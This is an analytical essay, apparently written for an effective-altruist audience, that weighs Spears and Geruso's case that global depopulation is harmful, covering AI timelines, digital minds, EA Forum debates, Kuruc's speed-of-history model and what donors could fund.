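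A high-fertility group grows much more slowly if even a small share of each generation leaves. Suppose a group makes up a thousandth of the world's 8 billion people and its women have three children each. If all the children stay and the women among them also have three, the group grows by about 46 percent a generation and reaches 8 billion in roughly 550 years. If a fifth of each generation instead has very few children or none, reaching 8 billion takes about 1,300 years. If a third do, the group stops growing.

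Geruso and Spears cite simulations published by Warren in 2015, which also suggest that a high-fertility group would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. So Geruso and Spears are probably right about the next three hundred years. Lifland's argument is stronger over thousands of years, because only one group has to succeed. High-fertility groups therefore make it unlikely that only 30 billion more people will ever be born, but the population could decline for several centuries before they reverse the trend.

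Sciubba (2026), a demographer who heads the Population Reference Bureau, accepts in *The Depopulation Panic* that the population will fall. But she objects that Spears and Geruso argue about the whole planet, although nobody makes policy at that scale. She thinks they should have offered a research agenda, for example on why housing has become so expensive for families. She also warns that governments could use their argument to justify restricting contraception. Karpf shares this fear and points out that Elon Musk, a prominent campaigner for higher birth rates, gave $10 million to support Spears and Geruso's research.

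Spears and Geruso reject coercion, and Spears adds that it doesn't work. Texas had repeatedly restricted abortion, but its fertility rate in 2023 was 1.8, lower than in any year before COVID. Sciubba's warning still matters when deciding whether to promote the book's message, but it doesn't affect whether depopulation would do harm.

### Protecting a smaller world

Spears and Geruso argue that a small population would be easier to wipe out, because some protections have a fixed cost, which is the same however many people they save. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. A 0.1 percent tax on 10 billion people would raise twice as much as a 50 percent tax on 10 million people who are equally rich.

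The example depends on a thousandfold fall in population, which would take almost a thousand years at 0.7 percent a year. In the final chapter, Spears and Geruso warn of a fall to a few hundred million people. With 300 million people, a tax of about 3.3 percent would raise as much as a 0.1 percent tax on 10 billion, and people would presumably pay that to stay alive.

The argument also covers only threats whose likelihood doesn't depend on population size, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. MacAskill worried more about nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. A smaller population has fewer people to defend against these, but also fewer who might build or use them, and the model excludes such threats.

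### Could depopulation come before AGI?

In the draft, Geruso and Spears imagine that artificial wombs and "synthetic nannies" might one day raise children, or that minds outside human bodies might take over from people. Technology may be racing towards abundance, they write, "but depopulation could win the race." They ask whether anyone should be confident that either will happen within 300 years, before the number of scientists has collapsed.

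If AI timelines are short, AGI will almost certainly arrive before the world's population falls below today's level. On the UN's projection, this would be true even if the forecasters who expect AGI within a few years were off by a century.

Spears and Geruso's point still holds in a weaker form, because they claim only that nobody should be sure about AI. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance that the world will still lack AGI in 2200 should worry about stagnation about a twentieth as much as they would if AI were not a possibility. That is much less worry than MacAskill described in 2022.

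AI might also raise birth rates by making children easier to bring up. In Hear This Idea's *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, Spears agreed that people would have more children if machines removed all the trouble of raising them, but he found it hard to see this happening soon. He pointed out that birth rates kept falling even as washing machines and infant formula made parenting easier. He doubted that artificial wombs would change much either, since parents would still have years of work after the birth. And AI might offer pleasures that compete with having children.

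### Would AI make human researchers more valuable?

Some growth models assume that machines can do everything a researcher does, which makes AI a substitute for people. Spears thinks AI may instead complement people, as the pencil and the spreadsheet did, though he doesn't claim to know which it will be. He told the economic commentator James Pethokoukis that if AI makes scientists more productive, the world loses more by having fewer of them.

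A simple formula shows what follows if he is right. Let N be the number of people doing research and M the amount of machine work, and suppose

research effort = N^a · M^(1−a)

where a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the work depends on people. Take a = 1/2. If machine work quadruples, total effort doubles, and so does the amount that one more person adds. Spears is right that AI of this kind makes each researcher more valuable.

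But depopulation does less and less harm in the same model. With a = 1/2, research effort grows at the average of the growth rates of N and M. If the number of researchers shrinks by 0.7 percent a year along with the population, machine work has to grow by only 0.7 percent a year to offset this. Steady progress requires research effort to grow by 3 percent a year, which would take only 6.7 percent annual growth in machine work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that.

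Depopulation would still limit progress if machines could not do some essential part of research at all. But for Spears's argument to matter over centuries, machines would have to remain unable to do that work for that long, and he gives no reason to expect this.

He has another answer for people who think that AI and robots will make up for a shortage of workers. He told Pethokoukis that nobody should settle for "good enough" when people could be making more progress towards longer, healthier and richer lives. If more people would mean faster progress, a smaller population is a loss even when progress is already fast. This is a fair reason to want more people, but it is a very different concern from the fear that progress might stop.

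### Who would want what AI produces?

People also help one another by wanting the same things. A baker won't make a whole pie to sell one slice, so anyone who wants a slice depends on other people wanting one too. Spears told Greenberg that when his mother had a rare cancer, the family had to drive to a larger city that had enough patients to keep a specialist in work. AI might make goods cheaply, he argues, but it may not want what people want, so it can't replace them as customers.

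AI could weaken this argument by reducing fixed costs. If a drug costs $1 billion to develop and each patient can pay $1,000, the developer needs a million patients. If AI cuts the cost to $10 million, 10,000 patients are enough. Rising incomes have a similar effect, since richer patients can pay more.

Some needs can be met only if enough people share them, no matter how much money is available. The host of Hear This Idea gave the example of a disease that affects one person in five million. About 1,600 people have such a disease today, and about 200 would in a world of a billion people. Doctors could not then enrol 500 patients in a trial at once, even if AI had made the treatment cheap to design. The argument is strongest for rare needs like this. Bus routes and sewers also need enough users, but those users only have to live close together, and people in a shrinking world could still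 gather in cities.

### Could digital minds replace the missing people?

Spears's most important reason to avoid depopulation is that billions of people would miss the chance to live good lives. The chapter for longtermists sets this argument aside and focuses on living standards, but the book relies on it. Automating research wouldn't replace those lives, because good experiences need someone to have them.

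Many people doubt that anything is lost when a possible person is never born, especially if the people who do live are just as happy. In Mounk's *Dean Spears & Michael Geruso on Why We Need More People*, Spears challenges the view that only average wellbeing matters. He describes a girl born in Uttar Pradesh, a poor state in northern India, who grows up to be a nurse, loves her family and is glad to be alive. If her wellbeing is below the average for all people who ever live, the average view implies that the world would have been better without her. Spears takes this as a sign that the number of good lives matters as well as their quality.

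His example counts against averaging, but it doesn't show that people should create more good lives. Someone can value the nurse's life once she exists and still see no loss if she is never born. Karpf responds to all such arguments that people should leave one another's reproductive choices alone. Spears and Geruso agree that nobody should force anyone to have children, and Spears says that something can matter and still be a free choice.

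The people in Spears's argument might include digital minds, which are possible AI systems or simulated brains whose experiences would matter morally. Spears told Hear This Idea that if AI turned out to be good at enjoying things in a morally relevant way, "then great." In the draft, he and Geruso accept that human depopulation might be "no big deal" if this happened, but ask whether readers are sure that it will.

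If digital minds are possible, people could copy them as fast as they could build computers to run them, so their number need not depend on births. Thirty billion digital minds would match all the human lives left in the 1.66 projection. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, digital minds could far outweigh the effect of low fertility.

Digital minds would replace the missing people only if they had experiences and those experiences were good. Companies build AI systems to do work, and a mind made for that purpose might not have a life worth living. Digital minds also wouldn't make a human life less valuable. If the two don't compete for resources, one more happy person adds as much good to a world full of digital minds as to a world with none.

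Short AI timelines don't resolve this uncertainty, since an AI system could take over all of science without anyone knowing whether it feels anything.

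## Should effective altruists make low fertility a priority?

Effective altruists use the term "cause area" for a problem they might devote money and work to. They usually judge a cause area by its scale, its neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and its tractability (how much extra effort would achieve). Low fertility could do serious harm and still rank low, because the same money might do more good elsewhere.

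### The Collinses' proposal

In June 2022, Malcolm and Simone Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates, proposed low fertility as a cause area on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They wrote the post, *Demographic Collapse* (2022), with a third author, who goes by hath. At 0.7 births per woman, the rate they expected South Korea to reach within two years, 100 Koreans would have 35 children, 12 grandchildren and 4 great-grandchildren.

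They thought cities would run out of money long before that. If a city spends half its budget on pensions and debt and its tax base shrinks by 30 percent, the money left for everything else falls by 60 percent. Their example was Detroit, which shrank by 60 percent and went bankrupt. Half of its $18 billion debt was owed for pensions and other staff costs.

They also worried about effective altruism itself. Judging from people they knew, they guessed that its members had about 0.7 children per woman. Genes influence political and social attitudes, so they argued that if open-minded people have few children, later generations will be more tribal and dogmatic. They proposed having large families with strong cultures of their own. They calculated that if one family had eight children in every generation, its descendants would outnumber the present world population after eleven generations.

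That calculation requires every descendant to have eight children. The Collinses themselves cite an estimate that 80 percent of children leave Quiverfull, a Christian movement known for very large families. At that rate, the eleventh generation would have about 176 members instead of 8.6 billion.

The EA Forum's *Population decline* page lists the post with a score of −31. One critic accused the Collinses of genetic determinism and said that worrying about whether "the right people" have children conflicts with giving everyone's interests equal weight. The Collinses replied that they wanted to preserve many cultures and feared a less tolerant future. They cited a study estimating that conservatives' larger families had raised the number of American adults opposed to same-sex marriage by 17 percent between 2004 and 2018.

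Politics made the reception worse. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a commenter linked to an article in which Simone Collins predicted that a "more conservative, pronatalist" faction could come to dominate effective altruism.

None of this refutes the fertility figures. Another commenter pointed out that readers often reject a true premise because it is one step away from a policy they find repugnant. The genetic argument is weak for a different reason. As the Collinses acknowledge, chance may matter more than personality in determining who leaves a high-fertility group.

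### Would the benefits last?

Another post, from November 2022, was much better received, scoring 119 on the EA Forum. It assumed longtermism and the view that an extra happy life makes the world better. On those assumptions, permanently raising the population by 1 percent does as much good as raising humanity's chance of survival by 1 percent of its present value. Extra births could therefore compete with work on existential risk if their effect on the population lasted.

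Some authors doubted that low fertility would have a lasting effect on how many minds exist. They thought people would more likely than not create digital minds within a thousand years, after which the number of minds would no longer depend on births. If people never created digital minds, they thought high-fertility groups would probably end the population decline anyway.

They also saw cheaper ways to get the other benefits of a large population. One is to raise the share of people who work in research, which is about 1 percent in the United States and would take 90 years to reach 6 percent if it grew by 2 percent a year. A donor who wants more people to survive a nuclear war can pay for refuges or emergency food production. They concluded that raising fertility was good, but that its benefits were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the top cause areas. They did not estimate the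 cost of raising fertility, so an extremely cheap method could change the ranking.

### The 2025 debate

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell reopened the question with an enthusiastic review of *After the Spike*, which came out in July 2025. He asked whether the average person helps or harms others, and whether a good life has value in itself. On the first question he followed Spears and Geruso, who argue that people help one another by finding ideas and by wanting the same things.

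On the second, Chappell used a thought experiment from the book. If half the people you love had never existed, you wouldn't miss them, but you are right to be glad they exist, and strangers' lives have the same kind of value. Nobody has a duty to have children, but he thinks an act can be good without being a duty, as donating a kidney is.

Readers voted on the statement "Depopulation is bad". Of the thirteen commenters whose votes appear beside their comments, eight disagreed and five agreed. People who comment may differ from people who only vote, and those who disagreed could believe that depopulation is good or that it hardly matters.

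Ben Smith, who had written a post on the subject in 2023, disagreed at 50 percent strength, though he was glad depopulation was getting more attention. He wanted governments and mainstream donors to pay for work on it, but didn't want money taken from AI safety, animal welfare or global poverty. He argued that AI could determine the long-term future within years or decades.

This is a strong objection to Chappell's description of low fertility as "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around". When commenters challenged him, he answered that low fertility was the only risk currently on course to cause extinction. But the UN expects more people to be alive in 2100 than today, and an AI takeover could happen long before then.

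Several commenters thought that work on low fertility could wait because they expected population decline to start only in the second half of the century. Another replied that low fertility reinforces itself because, as parents become a smaller share of voters, policy and culture do less to support them. Each decade of delay also makes the eventual stable population smaller. But in ten years donors will know much more about whether AI can replace human researchers, so waiting could keep them from spending heavily on a problem that has gone away.

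Others expected AI to make up for the lost output. Chappell answered, as Spears and Geruso do, that nobody should gamble civilization on AI doing so. That is a reason for some people to keep working on depopulation, but it doesn't show how many should.

Some commenters thought a smaller population would help the climate. Chappell replied that countries must cut emissions to zero within decades, before the population has fallen. Kuruc (2026) also argues, in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, that these benefits are far smaller than most people believe.

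Farmed animals are a harder problem for Chappell's side. A larger population eats more chickens and fish, and if those animals' suffering counts heavily, an extra person may do more harm than good. Some writers reply that people also reduce the number of wild insects, whose lives may be mostly suffering, though one parent in the debate remarked that having a baby is a very inefficient way to do this.

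The 2022 assessment expected factory farming to last a couple of centuries at most, while the benefits of a larger population would last longer. But the harm to animals is immediate, and the assessment doubted those later benefits. Someone who gives animals' interests great weight therefore can't be confident that extra births this decade are good.

A critic who focused on extreme suffering pointed out that doubling the population would raise the number of people with depression from 280 million to 560 million, and annual suicides from 700,000 to 1.4 million. Chappell's principle that more good is better is not enough to answer this objection, because a larger population also contains more bad, and his conclusion follows only if the good outweighs it.

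One commenter argued that even people who see no benefit in creating a happy person have a reason to worry about depopulation, because it would also harm people who would exist anyway. That is true, but the loss of new ideas would be small for people already alive. In the earlier worked example, productivity after fifty years is only about 4 percent higher with a constant population than with a shrinking one.

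### Would extra people only speed up history?

Kuruc works with Spears and Geruso at the Population Wellbeing Initiative, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, and he helped with the research for their book. He agreed that depopulation is bad, but put the strength of his agreement at only 60 percent because of an idea he was developing with Loren Fryxell. Suppose humanity will invent something fatal after 200 billion lives' worth of progress. Extra births today would then bring the invention forward without changing how many people ever live or how well they live.

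In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, Kuruc (2024) uses a growth equation in which technology depends only on the total person-years lived so far. In that equation, a person with a given place in the order of births finds the same technology whether born early or late. The economist Edmund Phelps once wrote that he would not halve the populations of the past, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc replies that halving them would probably only have delayed someone like Mozart. The wait would have been longer, but with half as many people alive in each year of it, the same total number would have missed his music.

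In a simpler example, Kuruc supposes that a better technology arrives after 100,000 person-years. A population of 100 needs 1,000 years to reach it, and a population of 500 needs 200. If an asteroid kills everyone in year 500, the small population has lived 50,000 person-years and never had the technology. The large one has lived 250,000, most of them with the technology. But if the technology itself kills everyone when it arrives, both populations live 100,000 person-years.

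So the value of extra people depends on what eventually ends humanity. It also depends on whether researchers duplicate each other's work or achieve more by collaborating, and on whether knowledge fades unless enough people are alive to use it. The table shows how a larger population affects the number of people who ever live and their average income.

| What causes extinction | Researchers duplicate work | Ideas rise in proportion to people | Researchers collaborate, or knowledge fades |
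|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| A fatal invention | Beneficial: more lives | Neutral | Harmful: fewer lives |
| A rogue person, one in so many born | Harmful: lower incomes | Neutral | Beneficial: higher incomes |
| Dangers that technology reduces | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| Crowding | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Permanently low fertility | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |

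The harmful result for a fatal invention follows from the growth equation, though it seems odd. If N people produce ideas at a rate proportional to N^λ, the number of person-years before the invention is proportional to N^(1−λ). With λ = 0.75, a common estimate that allows for duplicated research, doubling the population means 19 percent more person-years before the invention. With λ = 1.25, doubling it means 16 percent fewer person-years, because collaboration makes the invention arrive much sooner.

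Kuruc thinks the neutral cases for a fatal invention or a rogue person may be the most likely. He cites a forecasting tournament in which skilled generalist forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and subject experts at 6 percent. Both groups attributed only 0.004 percentage points of that risk to natural causes. He still expects extra people to be somewhat beneficial on average, because they help in so many of the other cases.

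His neutral result holds only if humanity eventually reaches the fatal invention. In Spears and Geruso's projection, fewer than 150 billion people are ever born. If the invention would arrive only after 200 billion births, the shrinking population never reaches it, but at least 50 billion fewer people ever live. Depopulation is then a loss for anyone who values those additional lives.

Danger may also build up with time rather than with the number of people born, as in the long stagnation MacAskill feared. If the yearly risk of war doesn't depend on population, extra people are beneficial because a larger population can reach safer technology sooner.

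AI weakens the link between births and invention. If machines do the research, the date of a fatal invention hardly depends on how many people there are. A larger population would then mean more lives lived before that date, but if the date is near, few of the extra people will be born in time.

### Could a shrinking world recover from a catastrophe?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two is far greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe at all, because extinction also prevents all future generations. Longtermists often use this argument to justify making extinction prevention the top priority, but it depends on the survivors' descendants eventually restoring the population.

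In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) show that the population recovers from a sudden loss of life in only one of three standard economic models of fertility. They divide the proportion of lives lost in the long run by the proportion lost at once. This ratio is 1 for extinction, below 1 if the population recovers, and above 1 if the initial loss leads to a larger one.

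In a Malthusian model, where land and other resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and raise more children until numbers recover. If social norms determine family size, survivors have no more children than before, and the ratio of long-run to initial population loss is 1. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents lose more income by spending time on children. When Alexandrie and Eden put numbers into this model, disasters that killed more than about 13 percent of people led to larger losses in the long run. The ratio peaked at just under 2.4 for a disaster that killed 35 percent, which implies that the population stays more than four-fifths smaller permanently. They treat that figure only as proof that a ratio above 1 is possible.

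Their most robust example doesn't depend on such numbers. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all factories, houses and other capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages don't change, so couples have as many children as they would have had without the war, and the population stays half as large as it would have been.

This doesn't make the war as bad as extinction, since half the future population still lives. Alexandrie and Eden's claim is about where an extra dollar does the most good, and it assumes governments already spend money where it saves the most lives in the present. An EA Forum summary of their chapter raises the further difficulty that donors can't buy protection against only one size of disaster. Money for pandemic prevention, for example, reduces the risk of both mild and catastrophic outbreaks.

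Low fertility could make recovery even harder because the number of survivors would keep falling. A later forum post combined this with Alexandrie and Eden's argument to warn of "irrecoverable collapse", in which neither population nor technology returns to its earlier level. The author added that people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels and that a second scientific revolution might never come. In *Population After a Catastrophe*, Pinsent (2023) also thinks preventing such disasters should rank alongside preventing existential ones, although he cites Luisa Rodriguez's argument that some groups would probably survive even if more than 90 percent of people died.

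However, Spears and Geruso accept that survivors of a severe collapse might not keep today's birth rates. They would lose much of the contraception, schooling and paid work that accompany small families. The danger is therefore clearest if a disaster kills many people but leaves modern life intact. Even then, the argument mainly supports preventing disasters and preserving knowledge, because a donor can do both without changing anyone's family size.

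### Coercion and Musk's money

The forum's moderators pinned a warning to the 2025 debate that some readers might come from places where governments restrict people's choices about having children in the name of population policy. Chappell opposes coercion, as do Spears and Geruso, who write in their chapter for longtermists that governments typically ruin lives and damage the economy when they force people to have children or forbid it. But donors can't control how a government uses their message. An authoritarian government could, for example, tax people without children, as the Soviet Union did. The Collinses wrote that the Soviet tax was the only policy they knew of with a large and largely undisputed effect, and that elected governments couldn't introduce one.

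Musk's $10 million gift adds to the suspicion. According to Population Connection's *Editor's Note, September 2025* (2025), the gift made it possible to found the Population Wellbeing Initiative. Population Connection campaigns for slower population growth and is hostile to the book, but it cites a 2023 Bloomberg article as its source. It also complains that none of the recent articles and interviews by or about Spears and Geruso mention the gift.

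Readers deserve to know who paid for research on a political subject, but the gift doesn't make the arguments wrong. Kuruc, who works at the same initiative, produced one of the most serious objections to his colleagues' case. The risk to effective altruists would be mainly to their reputation, because after the Collinses' post critics could easily portray support for this work as support for Musk's politics.

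### What could a donor buy?

For decades, governments have paid people to have children, with little success. Cheap childcare helps somewhat. The Collinses reported that Hungary's programme was widely considered a failure and that Poland's had raised births by 6 percent at most. They estimated that countries need a lasting increase of at least 25 percent.

Smith's 2023 post compared the cost of an extra birth with the cost of saving a life. He used an estimate that subsidies cost about $300,000 per additional birth in the United States, while a charity that distributes malaria nets could save a life in Nigeria for about $3,100. Even someone who values creating a life as highly as saving one would do almost a hundred times as much good per dollar by funding nets.

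A government might still decide that subsidies are worth it. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year and would need nearly a million more to raise fertility from 1.66 to 2.1 births per woman. At $300,000 per additional birth, that would cost almost $300 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of national output. No philanthropist could pay that for long, and the cost per birth might rise as the programme grew.

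Changing laws could be much cheaper than paying for births. Smith cited an estimate that American rules on children's car seats prevent 8,000 births a year. If each birth is worth the $3,100 it costs to save a life, changing the rules would be worth about $25 million a year. This leaves out any children the seats save, so it doesn't yet justify repeal, but it shows why a donor might do better by studying regulations.

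Spears and Geruso call for research before large programmes because nobody has yet shown how to bring fertility back to two children per woman and keep it there. Private money for such work is scarce. Some has come from Musk's gift and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk and gave the Collinses' organization $482,000 in 2022.

A modest research budget is easier to defend than a new cause area on the scale of AI safety, because it would cost less and governments could use the results if AI falls short of expectations. But donors need specific projects to fund, and Sciubba complains that the book lacks a research agenda. Donors could start with trials of cheaper family housing and studies of how births respond when a rule such as the car-seat law changes.
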